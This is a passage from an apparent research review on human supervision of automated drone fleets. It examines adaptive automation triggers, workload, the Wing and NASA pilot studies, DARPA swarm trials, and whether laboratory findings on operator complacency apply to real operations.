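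The system compares the time a participant takes on each of five kinds of task with an expected range. For a picture, the range is 10 to 13 seconds. A slower response adds one point to a tally that starts at 2, a faster one subtracts a point, and a response within the range leaves it unchanged. When the tally reaches 5, the automation goes up a level, and when it reaches 0, the automation goes down a level. The tally then returns to 2.

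Suppose a participant at the low level responds slowly to two pictures, answers a warning light in the expected time, and then re-routes the aircraft too slowly. Her tally rises from 2 to 3, then 4, stays at 4, and reaches 5, so the next pictures arrive at the medium level. Two fast responses would then return her to the low level. Moving up takes three net slow responses and moving down takes two net fast ones, so a participant at the medium level who was equally likely to be fast or slow would move down rather than up 60 per cent of the time.

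Response time is a poor guide to complacency. At the high level, the rule moves a participant who accepts the aid's answer after four seconds without counting towards less automation, and one who counts carefully and answers after 14 seconds towards more. It would happen to give work back to the complacent participant, but it would also take work away from the careful one.

Participants could also influence the trigger by choosing which tasks to do quickly. In an earlier experiment, one participant reported hurrying through the aircraft health task because it needed only a click and was easier than counting diamonds. This kept the automation low and made the participant appear to be coping, but left less attention for the other tasks.

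### Adaptive levels, static levels and a timer

In the first experiment of the series, participants did better on the pictures and on other tasks when the level of automation adapted than when it stayed constant. They also preferred the adaptive version and felt it reduced their workload. But the rule raised the level more often than it lowered it, and tended to leave people at high levels, where Ruff and Calhoun thought complacency was more likely.

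They say this happens because a high level of automation improves performance, which makes the conditions for stepping down harder to meet. This is puzzling, because better performance was supposed to bring the level down. Miller's later results suggest a possible answer. Participants were more accurate at the high level but no faster, averaging 12.5 seconds per picture compared with 12.0 at the low level. A trigger based only on speed would not respond to the extra accuracy.

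The researchers then changed the rule to make it easier for the level of automation to drop. With the revised rule, participants analysed pictures faster and more accurately than with a fixed level, and the automation stayed at a lower level. In Miller's experiment, participants under this kind of rule spent 64 per cent of the time at the low level and 18 per cent at each of the other two.

These improvements could come from changing the level of automation at all, rather than from changing it when the operator needed it. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this with 24 participants in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The level depended on performance for one group, while for the other it changed on a timer, at a frequency taken from an earlier adaptive experiment. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly.

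The timer keeps the changes but removes their link to the operator's performance. If that link were essential, the timer group should have done worse, so the result weakens the claim that adaptation works by giving people help when they struggle and work when they can manage it. The link may still help. If each group had 12 people, a difference would have had to be about 0.85 standard deviations to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

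The result is weaker evidence on whether giving work back helps, because a timer that raises and lowers the automation level also returns work to the operator, just at arbitrary moments. In a 1996 study, manual work on a fixed schedule also improved monitoring. Neither ALOA group had a static level, so the comparison can't show that either kind of change was better than none.

A change of level may help simply by attracting attention. If so, more changes might help more, but the performance-based group had significantly more changes than the timer group and did no better. In a study of 32 participants, Miller compared the usual rule with one that gave more weight to important tasks, so that a single slow response to an unidentified aircraft could raise the level. The level changed nearly twice as often under the weighted rule, but accuracy and speed on the pictures did not improve significantly.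 A few changes may be enough to keep people alert, but these results don't support frequent switching.

Ruff and colleagues recommended a "yoked" design as the next step, in which each person in the timer group gets the same changes at the same moments as a partner whose performance triggered them. Both people would then get the same number of changes, but both would still get work back. Testing whether the work itself matters would need another group, whose screens announce the same changes while their tasks stay the same. In *Performance-Based Adaptive Automation*, Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues (2021) instead returned to the trigger, studying the number of task types and the response-time measures used to change the level of automation.

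### What accuracy at each level can show

Miller's figures come closest to showing how ALOA participants handled an aid's errors while the level was changing. The aid was right 80 per cent of the time. Participants' final answers were right 62 per cent of the time at the low level, 72 at the medium and 86 at the high.

At the medium level, they would have done better by confirming every recommendation without looking. At the high level, they beat the aid, so they must have rejected some wrong answers. If they accepted a share *a* of the right recommendations and rejected a share *d* of the wrong ones, then

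accuracy = 0.8*a* + 0.2*d*

If the aid was also 80 per cent reliable during the periods at the high level, participants must have caught at least about 30 per cent of its errors to reach an accuracy of 86 per cent. This minimum assumes that they accepted every right recommendation. If they rejected some, *d*, the share of errors they caught, must have been higher. For the medium level, the same equation allows any value of *d* from 0 to 1.

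The rise in accuracy doesn't mean that people monitored better with more automation. At the high level, participants only had to reject a wrong answer, while at the other levels they had to find the right one among eight. Someone who ignored every picture at the high level could still get 80 per cent right, because the system would accept the aid's answers for her. The level also depended partly on how fast participants worked, so comparing levels meant comparing different people and moments.

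### Letting the operator choose

In another ALOA experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, each participant worked with both adaptive and adaptable automation. In the adaptable condition, participants could change the level of automation on the picture task at any time. They did slightly better on a separate change detection task than in the adaptive condition, but took slightly longer to analyse the pictures.

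Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level helped keep participants involved and alert to unexpected events. Choosing also takes time, which could explain the slower picture analysis. But the gain on the other task might have come from the levels people chose rather than from choosing itself. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the high level, while less extraverted participants tended to choose the medium one. The high level could have left those who chose it more time to watch for changes elsewhere.

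This pattern is a concern for preventing complacency because the right level of automation depends on how reliable the aid is and how much harm its errors do, and extraversion affects neither. An operator who already checks too little can also choose the level at which unchecked advice takes effect automatically. To find out whether adaptable automation makes this worse, experimenters would need to record what happens to wrong recommendations at the levels people choose.

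### Adding an aid for air and ground vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested adaptive automation that takes work away from the operator. Sixteen people each ran 12 five-minute reconnaissance missions with one aircraft and one ground vehicle. They identified targets from the aircraft, helped the ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio messages, and pressed the space bar if they noticed a symbol move on the map.

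In the manual condition, participants had no aid. In the static condition, an aid took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the aid took over at that point only if the participant had detected fewer than half of the first four symbol movements. The table gives results for the second half of each mission, except for workload, which participants rated from 0 to 100 for the whole mission.

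| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol movements detected | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants in the manual condition did the largest share of the work and noticed the fewest symbol movements, which shows that having more to do can make people less observant. The simplest explanation is overload, which giving work back would have made worse. The moving symbols measured awareness of the map, so these percentages don't show how often people caught errors by the target-identification aid.

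The advantage of adaptive over static automation is harder to explain. The aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so participants had almost the same help in both conditions. Detecting every movement in the other four missions would have raised the adaptive average by only about 3.6 percentage points over the static average, but the difference was 14.9 points. Parasuraman and colleagues got the same statistical results when they left out the participants who hadn't received the aid. Withholding the aid from people who didn't need it therefore can't account for most of the advantage, and the experiment doesn't show what did.

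They also report that the aid brought 13 initially weaker participants up to the level of three stronger ones in the easier missions. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway. Participants were grouped by whether they had noticed enough of four movements, so an unlucky participant could start in the weaker group and improve without the aid. Comparison with the manual condition shows that the aid helped overall, but three people are too few to establish that it made the groups equal.

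### Periodic alerts during quiet missions

A designer can also try to return the operator's attention to the mission without giving her more work. MIT's four-hour boredom study suggested a way to do this, because its second-best performer frequently turned back to the screen between distractions. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to produce the same habit with chimes that sounded more often, then less often, in a regular cycle.

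Nine students each supervised four vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days, one with the chimes and one without. The experimenters balanced the order of the sessions. The students wore wireless headphones so they could hear the chimes anywhere in the room. They could again eat, talk and use their own laptops.

The chimes had no significant effect on mission scores or on how participants divided their attention, though average scores were somewhat lower with them. But these students were distracted for only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in the earlier study, so most of them didn't much need reminding. Some said the chimes confused them because they were already using the interface when it prompted them to pay attention.

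Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that alerts can help distracted operators but may not suit attentive ones. The evidence that they help distracted operators comes from one participant, who was distracted for 31 per cent of the session with chimes. He was more attentive when the chimes were more frequent, and he scored above the group's average in that session but below it in the session without chimes. His own score was lower with the chimes than without them, but the session with chimes was his first, so lack of practice may have hidden a benefit.

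He was also the only one of the nine whose attention correlated significantly and positively with the chimes. Even if the chimes have no effect, nine independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 37 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of producing at least one significant correlation. The researchers proposed repeating the experiment with people who have difficulty sustaining attention, and considering alerts that respond to what the operator is doing. To measure complacency, such an experiment would also need planted errors in the vehicles' plans.

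## Studies with working drone pilots and fleet software

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or cadets using software that researchers had built for the purpose. A few recent studies have come closer to real supervision. The closest is *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), by Oregon State University and the drone delivery company Wing. Wing's pilots supervised simulated deliveries on the company's own interface, and the study tested whether their workload, awareness or attention suffered as the number of aircraft rose.

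### What a Wing pilot does

According to Wing, its system plans and flies the routes and checks itself for faults, while each pilot oversees many flights across a service area. Software also assigns the orders. The pilot has essentially two commands, "Pause" and "Land now". "Pause" stops further take-offs, while aircraft already in the air finish their deliveries and return. "Land now" is very rarely used, and the evaluation left it out.

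The pilots' main job in the simulation was to decide when to pause. Their left monitor showed the delivery map and a weather report, and their right monitor showed crewed aircraft in the area and a chat channel. They had to pause if a crewed aircraft was below a set altitude and inside the inner circle of the traffic display, or on course to enter it. They also had to pause if the weather became unsuitable.

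Seven pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six were men aged 28 to 45 who had been in their current job for one month to four and a half years. Each flew two 60-minute trials on the same day. In the first trial, three pilots had 10 "nests", the sites that Wing's drones fly from, and the other three had 24. Both groups had about 30 aircraft in flight. In the second trial, all six pilots had 24 nests and an average of 76 aircraft in flight. The average was about 90 in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why.

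Every trial had the same six ten-minute periods. The first, third and fifth were uneventful. One crewed aircraft came near in the second period and two in the fourth, and the weather turned bad in the sixth. The pilot needed to watch the crewed aircraft without pausing, but should have paused for the rest of the trial when the weather turned bad.

The researchers estimated workload from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. On their scale of 0 to 100, values below 20 mean underload and values of 60 or more mean overload. They also interrupted each pilot five times in every ten-minute period, twice for workload ratings and three times for questions about the situation.

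| | 10 nests | 24 nests, fewer aircraft | 24 nests, more aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Trial | First | First | Second |
| Average number of aircraft in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload according to pilots' ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Share of viewing time on the traffic display | 53% | 55% | 60% |
| Share of viewing time on the delivery interface | 22% | 20% | 18% |
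| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Average workload was nearly the same in all three conditions and never came near overload. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. They trace that theory to research on ground robots in the early 2010s, but the experiments with two and five simulated aircraft described earlier had already supported it by 2004. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, still describes larger fleets as a possible cause of higher workload and poorer awareness.

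### Why the extra aircraft added so little work

Wing's pilots supervised more aircraft in the second trial but had no more decisions to make. Each trial had three staged encounters with crewed aircraft and one weather change, whether 30 or 76 drones were in flight. The pilots spent more than half their viewing time on the traffic display, and the number of crewed aircraft on it didn't depend on the size of Wing's fleet.

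The pilots looked at the delivery interface less when it showed more aircraft. Based on the published viewing times, they averaged about 683 seconds each in the first trial, which had the smaller load, and 574 in the second. That is 24 seconds per aircraft in flight over the hour in the first trial and less than 8 in the second. This would be a serious loss of attention if every drone needed checking, but none did in this simulation because the delivery software always worked. The result therefore can't show whether eight seconds would be enough to catch a drone that was doing something wrong.

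If each aircraft needed the pilot's help once every 100 flight hours, a pilot with 29 aircraft in the air would have to step in about every three and a half hours, and one with 76 about every 80 minutes. The researchers left out the "land now" command, and so removed the part of the job most likely to grow with the number of aircraft.

A pilot with far fewer aircraft can have a harder job. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a wildfire simulation, also led by Julie Adams, in which certified pilots supervised four large aircraft. They took spoken instructions from an "air boss", answered by radio, listened to the pilots of crewed aircraft, and changed flight paths to avoid collisions. They could supervise all four, but they performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two appeared at once from distant places. By contrast, the period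 with two crewed aircraft in the Wing trials had some of the lowest workload estimates.

The number of aircraft is a poor way to compare workload between different jobs, though it may still matter within a single job, particularly if each additional aircraft adds radio calls and course changes.

### The weather change

The weather report was a few lines of aviation code on a slide. About two minutes into the last period, an experimenter replaced it with a new report. In the first trial, the important change was in wind speed, which rose from 12 to 22 knots. The researchers describe no alert, and the pilots often took some time to notice the change.

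Two yes-or-no questions followed. At four and a half minutes, the pilot had to say whether he expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. At eight minutes, he had to say whether he expected the system's operability to change in the next two minutes. The researchers counted "no" as correct only if the pilot had already paused deliveries.

In the first trial, four of the six pilots had not paused when they were asked the first question, a little over two minutes after the change. Three of those four still had not paused by the second question, at almost six minutes. The first question was a hint, since asking a pilot whether he expects to change the system's status gives him a reason to check the weather.

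The overall scores of more than 92 per cent hide these lapses. The published percentages, together with the description of the errors, allow a more detailed count:

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions after the weather change | 5 of 12 correct (42%) | 10 of 12 correct (83%) |
| All other questions | 95 of 96 correct (99%) | 94 of 96 correct (98%) |

The correct answer to all the other yes-or-no questions was "no". The remaining questions asked which aircraft seemed the most erratic, and the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display unless it showed a staged encounter. A pilot who always answered "no" and named any aircraft on the display would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions in a trial right, or 78 per cent, without noticing the staged encounters or the weather.

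Adams and colleagues attribute the poor weather results to the briefings, and they attribute the improvement to learning. They didn't tell the first two pilots when the report would change, but told later pilots to expect an update 45 minutes into the trial, give or take ten. The briefings can't be the whole explanation, because at most two of the six pilots lacked this information, so at least two of the four who were slow to pause had it.

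Learning probably explains much of the improvement. By the second trial, the pilots knew that bad weather might arrive near the end, so the first trial is a better guide to how they respond to a surprise. The improvement is also uncertain. The number of pilots who answered the first of the two questions wrongly fell from four to one. Even if nobody got worse, a change in three pilots has a *p*-value of 0.25 on an exact test.

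Six pilots are also too few to estimate how common such lapses are. Four of the six (67 per cent) were slow, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 96 per cent.

Whether the slow pilots were complacent depends on how often they should have looked at the weather report. Deliveries continued unless they intervened, and nothing prompted them to, which also makes it hard to catch a problem that automation has missed. However, no aid was watching the weather, so they were not overlooking an aid's error. In the ten minutes before the last period, the three pilots with 10 nests looked at the report for an average of only ten seconds each. Ten seconds is reasonable for a report that changes once an hour, but too little for a pilot who knows the change is due within minutes.

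Some pilots may have read the new report and decided that 22 knots was acceptable. The scoring does not distinguish them from pilots who never looked at it. The eye-tracking data could separate the two groups, because it should show whether each pilot looked at the report between the change and the first question.

The experimenters also replaced the pilots' usual tools with the slide, because Wing's tools show live weather, which the experimenters could not alter. The lapses show that experienced operators with a light workload can take several minutes to act on a change that nothing draws to their attention, but we can't infer from them how often Wing's pilots overlook bad weather at work, where the display is different.

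### Order, sample size and the lack of planted errors

All six pilots supervised the smaller number of aircraft first, so practice could have offset the workload added by the extra aircraft in the second trial. Practice seems to have mattered. During the first trial, estimated workload fell from between 32 and 34 in the first uneventful period to about 25 in the third, and many pilots said they had not known what to expect. The pilots also consulted manuals or asked questions 289 times in the first trial and 38 times in the second. If half of them had started with the larger number of aircraft, the researchers could have separated the effects of practice and fleet size.

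The two weeks differed by accident. Practice doesn't distort a comparison between them, because all the pilots were in their second trial. Workload was similar with about 90 aircraft and with about 62, which supports the researchers' view, but each group had only a few pilots.

With six people, the average change between two trials must be at least slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes to be statistically significant. A lack of significant differences is therefore weak evidence that fleet size has no effect. But the averages are so close that a large increase in workload seems unlikely, unless practice offset it.

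One test did find that workload rose with the number of aircraft, late in the period with two crewed aircraft, but the effect was tiny. The test also treated workload in each second as a separate measurement. Because a person's workload hardly changes from one second to the next, this can make chance patterns look significant.

The most serious limitation for the study of complacency is that the researchers planted no automation errors. They defined performance as workload, awareness and focus of attention, so they could not calculate a failure detection rate. A pilot who watched the crewed traffic and the weather but had stopped checking the drones could have produced the same results.

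The pilots' own ratings suggest that underload is the greater danger. A pilot who gave the lowest possible rating to every kind of workload would have scored 14 on the converted scale, and the average in the second trial was only 18. The researchers asked the pilot something every two minutes on average. A real shift is longer and has no such questions, so it may be even less engaging.

Adams and colleagues planned a second phase that would vary factors they expected to matter more, such as the size of the area, the density of aircraft and the variety of the terrain. Adams was still presenting the first phase at a NASA meeting in July 2025, and the team does not appear to have published results from the second.

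### A workload model that predicted overload

The team also predicted the pilots' workload with IMPRINT Pro, a program that simulates the tasks in a job. The program normally adds the same amount of workload for every aircraft. Adams and colleagues thought this was wrong for pilots who mostly scan a display, because people can search a larger set of objects without taking proportionally longer. They assumed that workload rises with the logarithm of the number of aircraft:

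*w* = *a* + *b* ln *n*

Here *w* is workload, *n* is the number of aircraft, and *b* sets how quickly workload grows. Since ln 1 = 0, *a* is the workload from monitoring one aircraft. Writing *r* for *b*/*a* gives

*w* = *a*(1 + *r* ln *n*)

The second form is more convenient because *r* is a ratio, so researchers can estimate it from measures such as search times without converting them into units of workload. Adams and colleagues set *r* at 0.5, based on earlier work with drones and robot swarms.

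With this value, each doubling of the fleet adds 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, times the workload of monitoring one aircraft. Going from 29 aircraft to 76 multiplies workload by

(1 + 0.5 ln 76)/(1 + 0.5 ln 29) = 3.17/2.68 ≈ 1.18

Under the program's usual rule, it would multiply workload by 2.6.

The full simulation, which included the staged events and the researchers' questions, predicted an average workload of 77.8 for the smaller number of aircraft and 91.8 for the larger, both well into overload. Predicted workload exceeded 65 even in the uneventful periods and reached 119 when two crewed aircraft appeared during the second trial, partly because the model treated them as two independent problems. Average workload measured by the sensors was about 29 in both trials.

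The model's workload predictions were roughly three times too high. It predicted an 18 per cent increase, but the measured increase was less than 1 per cent. Fitting the formula to the measured averages would give an *r* of about 0.01, which would mean that fleet size hardly affects workload. But this estimate includes any benefit from practice, so it would be unwise to use it to set the size of a real fleet.

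Adams and colleagues blame the limitations of the program and the lack of accurate models for this kind of work, and say they expected the measured values to be lower. A score of 60 may also mean different things on the two scales, because the program adds up the demands of each task while the sensor method infers workload from the body's responses. Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025) re-examined whether the number of aircraft per person drives workload when the aircraft are highly autonomous, in *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations*.

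A better workload model would help regulators avoid needlessly strict limits, but it would not predict complacency. The pilots who responded slowly to the weather were far from overloaded.

### Communication and the number of aircraft

In 2025 and 2026, several publications reported that communication matters more to an operator's workload than the number of aircraft. Commercial UAV News called communication requirements the "primary driver" of changes in workload and performance, and DRONELIFE's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026) reported the same. But Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* limited the finding to "this particular set of operations".

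All three reports refer to a July 2025 meeting of a NASA-sponsored working group on operations in which a few people manage many aircraft. The record of that meeting, *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), compiled by the research company Aptima, attributes the finding to a talk by Adams, who presented the Wing results and then compared three uses of drones. The reports therefore repeat one researcher's conclusion and don't independently support the Wing evaluation.

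The Wing trials could not have produced this finding, because the pilots had nobody to talk to. They did not communicate with staff at the nests, and less than 1 per cent of their glances went to the chat channel. The wildfire simulation is a more likely source, since its pilots had to follow and answer the radio. But they supervised four aircraft, so that study alone can't show whether radio traffic matters more than fleet size.

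The idea is still plausible, because a radio call may come while the pilot is dealing with another problem, whereas the pilot can choose when to look at a map. Testing the idea requires varying the number of aircraft and the amount of communication separately.

Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, describe an experiment planned for 30 people with drone or pilot qualifications, who watch recordings of two or four aircraft. A memory task interrupts the recording for short or long periods, rarely or often, and the participants then answer questions about what the aircraft are doing. The interruptions stand in for radio calls and other distractions. Participants can't intervene in a recording, so the design measures what they know about the situation, not whether they would correct a failure. In a separate simulation by NASA and the aircraft company Wisk, one supervisor oversaw three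 autonomous aircraft. According to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, the measurements included response times to communications, task delays, awareness and workload.

Regulators at the 2025 meeting described a wide range of fleet sizes. In European delivery and inspection flights, one operator typically handles four aircraft and sometimes ten. In New Zealand, one person may supervise up to three aircraft for agricultural spraying. At one drone show, two pilots flew 600 aircraft with four observers and a project manager. The panel also concluded that people who supervise highly automated aircraft need regular tasks to stay aware of the situation, which is a reason, separate from overload, to limit fleet size.

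### NASA's operators and the jump to ten aircraft

NASA's own research gives a less optimistic picture than the Wing evaluation. Much of it uses a ground control station called MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans). Operators fly small drones, real or simulated, as stand-ins for future air taxis and other larger aircraft.

*MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, describes tests of an early version of the station with six operators in simulation and seven in real flights, each in charge of one aircraft. The operators generally liked the system but complained of frequent nuisance alerts. At least one did not notice until after the flight that the station had lost its link. Someone who did notice a lost link reported being told that this was normal. Politowicz and colleagues warn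 that operators who keep dismissing needless alerts may start dismissing every alert unread.

These problems occurred with only one aircraft to watch. When the researchers themselves controlled two aircraft at once, one real and one simulated, they found it hard to keep track of the one not selected on the display. They recommended letting operators switch aircraft with one click and requiring them to confirm which one is selected before sending a command.

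In a later MPATH study, according to the magazine Aerospace America, researchers from NASA and the Florida Institute of Technology flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor, and then ran simulations in which one supervisor monitored several. They also showed operators still pictures of a display with ten aircraft. The operators doubted that they could monitor so many, and the researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface.

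The operators were commenting on pictures of one design, and nobody measured how well they could supervise ten moving aircraft. The results therefore don't support one consultant's interpretation that more than four aircraft would be a problem. Politowicz said the number depends on what the operator has to do.

The operators also said they would have to leave routine work to the automation to have time for emergencies. This division of work is sensible, but according to the attentional account, it is also how complacency begins. A study of larger fleets would therefore need to include errors in the routine work they hand over.

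NASA has tested one such division of labour in simulated package deliveries. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) closed part of the airspace without warning, so that pilots had to re-route several drones at once. Pilots with automated help responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported a much lower workload than those who re-routed by hand. But nearly all pilots avoided the closed airspace with or without the help, which left little room for the automation to improve safety. The faster responses also don't show whether pilots checked the automated routes.

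The pandemic kept the pilots out of the laboratory, so they told a researcher which commands to enter. The researchers considered this an effective way to collect the data. However, pilots may think more about a command when they say it aloud than when they click a button, so the method could make over-acceptance less likely than in normal use.

*Lessons Learned* (Braun, 2025) describes another NASA simulation, in which 11 people each supervised six drones delivering emergency supplies after a hurricane. They had to schedule every flight through a traffic management system that kept the drones at least a minute apart, and they found it difficult to space their requests. A typical participant completed 83 per cent of the tasks, and one who struggled completed 55 per cent. Braun suggests that automation could recommend launch times. That would probably help with scheduling, but it would also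 give operators new recommendations to check.

### One commander and more than 100 robots

The largest fleets come from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that aimed for a swarm of 250 aircraft and ground vehicles. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams's team reports that one person can supervise more than 100 such vehicles. According to KTVZ's *One person can supervise a ‘swarm’ of 100 unmanned autonomous vehicles*, the commander could supervise the swarm without an excessive workload.

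Unlike the other studies with large numbers of vehicles, this one used physical robots outdoors, where they got in each other's way and had real positioning errors. The commander chose tactics for the vehicles to carry out instead of controlling them one by one. Adams told DroneDJ that no single person could drive so many vehicles. As with Wing's pilots, the number of decisions could stay manageable because it did not rise in proportion to the number of vehicles.

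Another OFFSET team asked whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes tests of its system at five urban training ranges over four years. The trials mainly tested whether a swarm of that size could work at all. A mission with 100 robots may succeed even if the operator overlooks five that have failed, but overlooking five failed delivery drones above a city could lead to someone being injured.

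The swarm trials may still contain useful evidence about missed failures. In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown (2023) studied how often and for how long vehicles in the Oregon State team's swarm blocked one another. A blocked vehicle can't complete its part of a tactic, so each blockage is a small, unplanned failure with a known start and end. Researchers could compare these records with the commander's instructions to see how many blockages the commander dealt with and how quickly. They would have to leave out blockages that cleared by themselves or that the commander had good reason to ignore.

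## Whether the laboratory results carry over to real operations

Suppose participants in a simulator catch half of the failures an experimenter plants, and a safety manager concludes that her company's pilots will catch about half of the real ones. Her conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Students behave like trained operators.
2. Behaviour when failures are frequent predicts behaviour when they are rare.
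3. A short session with nothing at stake resembles a working shift.
4. The simulated task is the real job.
5. An error that someone misses in the simulator corresponds to a loss of safety in flight.

A manager choosing between two displays only needs to know which one works better. Experienced pilots might catch more failures than students with either display, and still do better with the one that helped students most. The percentage of failures that students caught would then be useless for predicting how many pilots would catch, but the same display would still be the better choice.

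### Students and trained operators

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) gives the fullest account of who takes part in these experiments. It is the final report of project A26, which the US aviation regulator funded, and includes a review of about 100 papers published between 2010 and 2020. Participants were often students (in 28 of the papers, going by the review's citations), and they generally had neither a drone pilot's certificate nor other aviation experience. Only one evaluation reported participants who had worked with drones. Even participants with military affiliations had no piloting experience, with one exception.

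Bass, Amey and colleagues (2022) reviewed the same kind of experiment in *Participant Characteristics in Human-in-the-Loop Studies with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles including Aircraft* and found it still unclear what characteristics a supervisor of several vehicles should have. Seven of the nine authors also worked on the A26 report, so the two reviews are not independent.

These reviews show that researchers have rarely tested trained operators, but not that trained operators would behave differently. Whether the laboratory results carry over also depends on whom companies hire. Industry experts told ASSURE that delivery supervisors would probably have some training but might have only a high-school education. A student with an hour's practice may be a fair stand-in for such a supervisor on the first day of work.

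Laboratory participants with an hour of practice represent experienced supervisors less well than new ones, because an hour is too short to reproduce two opposing effects of experience. After a year, a supervisor will know what normal operation looks like and can check it with less effort, which should help her catch failures. But she will also have watched thousands of flights in which nothing went wrong, and according to Parasuraman and Manzey, each uneventful period strengthens the habit of looking elsewhere.

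Results can also differ between groups of inexperienced people. ASSURE describes an experiment by Chien and colleagues in which people from several cultures used an automated route planner. Participants from "face" cultures, where a person's dignity depends on social relationships, tended to accept its recommendations, while those from cultures that base self-worth on other things were less likely to do so. An acceptance rate measured at one American university may therefore not hold for students elsewhere, let alone for working pilots.

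A few studies have used experienced operators. The five operators in the first study by Porat and colleagues had spent four to seven years operating military drones. With the original display, which showed one aircraft's readings at a time, they needed five minutes to check each aircraft, so checking all five took about 25 minutes. They took 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault. The researchers then put all the aircraft on one screen and marked abnormal readings. The same operators now checked an aircraft in two minutes and detected most faults early, after about five seconds on average. Going from five aircraft to ten did not slow them down.

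These operators' years of experience had not made up for a poor display, and a better one helped them as it would probably help students. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the same five people used each display in turn, at least a month apart. The researchers varied the display and the number of aircraft but not the reliability of the warnings, so the results don't show whether experienced operators would notice that a warning system was faulty.

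Laboratory studies suggest that the more of a task is automated, the better people perform while the automation works and the worse they cope when it fails. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported testing this trade-off with professional control-room operators in a nuclear plant simulator. They did not find it, and they questioned whether it applies to complex work.

Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to Jamieson and Skraaning's choice of automation and to their measure of operators' awareness of the situation. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, which is half of the trade-off, and may have been too small to detect the effect. Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off.

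Because of these objections, the experiment doesn't refute the laboratory finding, but it does make it unsafe to assume that the finding holds for professionals. How much this matters for drones depends on who supervises them. Nuclear operators train for years and work in crews, so they can correct one another. A newly hired delivery supervisor probably has more in common with the students than with nuclear operators.

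### Frequent and rare failures

Real failures are too rare to study the way experimenters study planted ones. Suppose each aircraft needs the operator's help once in every 1,000 hours of supervised flight. To observe 30 such events, a researcher would need 30,000 aircraft-hours. A two-hour session with four aircraft provides eight, so the researcher would need 3,750 sessions. An operator with 30 aircraft in the air would supervise the same 30,000 aircraft-hours in 1,000 hours of work, or about six months of full-time shifts.

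Even then, the result would be imprecise. If pilots caught 15 of the 30 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 33 to 67 per cent.

The figure of once in 1,000 hours is invented, and ASSURE found no data on how often unscheduled events happen in practice. Industry experts predicted that each aircraft would have an unexpected event about once a week and would handle most of them itself. At that rate, an aircraft that flew 40 hours a week and handled 24 of 25 events without help would need a person once in 1,000 flight hours.

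With that rate, the operator's experience of failure is very different from a participant's:

| | Errors or failures to catch | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| ALOA image and weapon tasks, more reliable aid | About 16 in two hours | 7.5 minutes |
| Naval experiment with near-perfect automation | 2 in 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Imagined delivery pilot with 30 aircraft | 1 in 1,000 aircraft-hours | 33 hours |

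The automation that Foroughi and colleagues reasonably called near-perfect failed about 100 times as often as this pilot's fleet would. The ALOA aid was wrong more than 250 times as often as the fleet would fail.

Frequent failures in the laboratory probably make operators look more vigilant than they would be at work. Each failure a participant notices reminds her that the automation can be wrong, and the next one comes before the effect of that reminder fades. A pilot who sees one failure in four shifts gets few reminders. Participants also know they are in an experiment and may guess that something will go wrong, whereas a pilot has good reason to expect an ordinary day.

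However, operators at work could detect a smaller share of failures without being more complacent. Under the square-root rule described earlier, if failures became 250 times rarer, an ideal operator would wait about 16 times as long between checks and so catch a smaller share of the failures that need a quick response. Experiments with frequent failures may understate complacency if real operators reduce their checks by even more than this. Finding out whether they do requires measuring how often they check and estimating how often they should.

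The problem is less serious for automation that often makes errors in real use. In *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, a review meant to inform future standards, McCarley and Wickens distinguish two meanings of reliability. One is the chance that software breaks down, which engineers try to keep extremely low. The other is how often automation that is working correctly gets the answer wrong because the task is uncertain, such as predicting whether two aircraft will come too close. The laboratory figures of 70 or 90 per cent describe the second kind.

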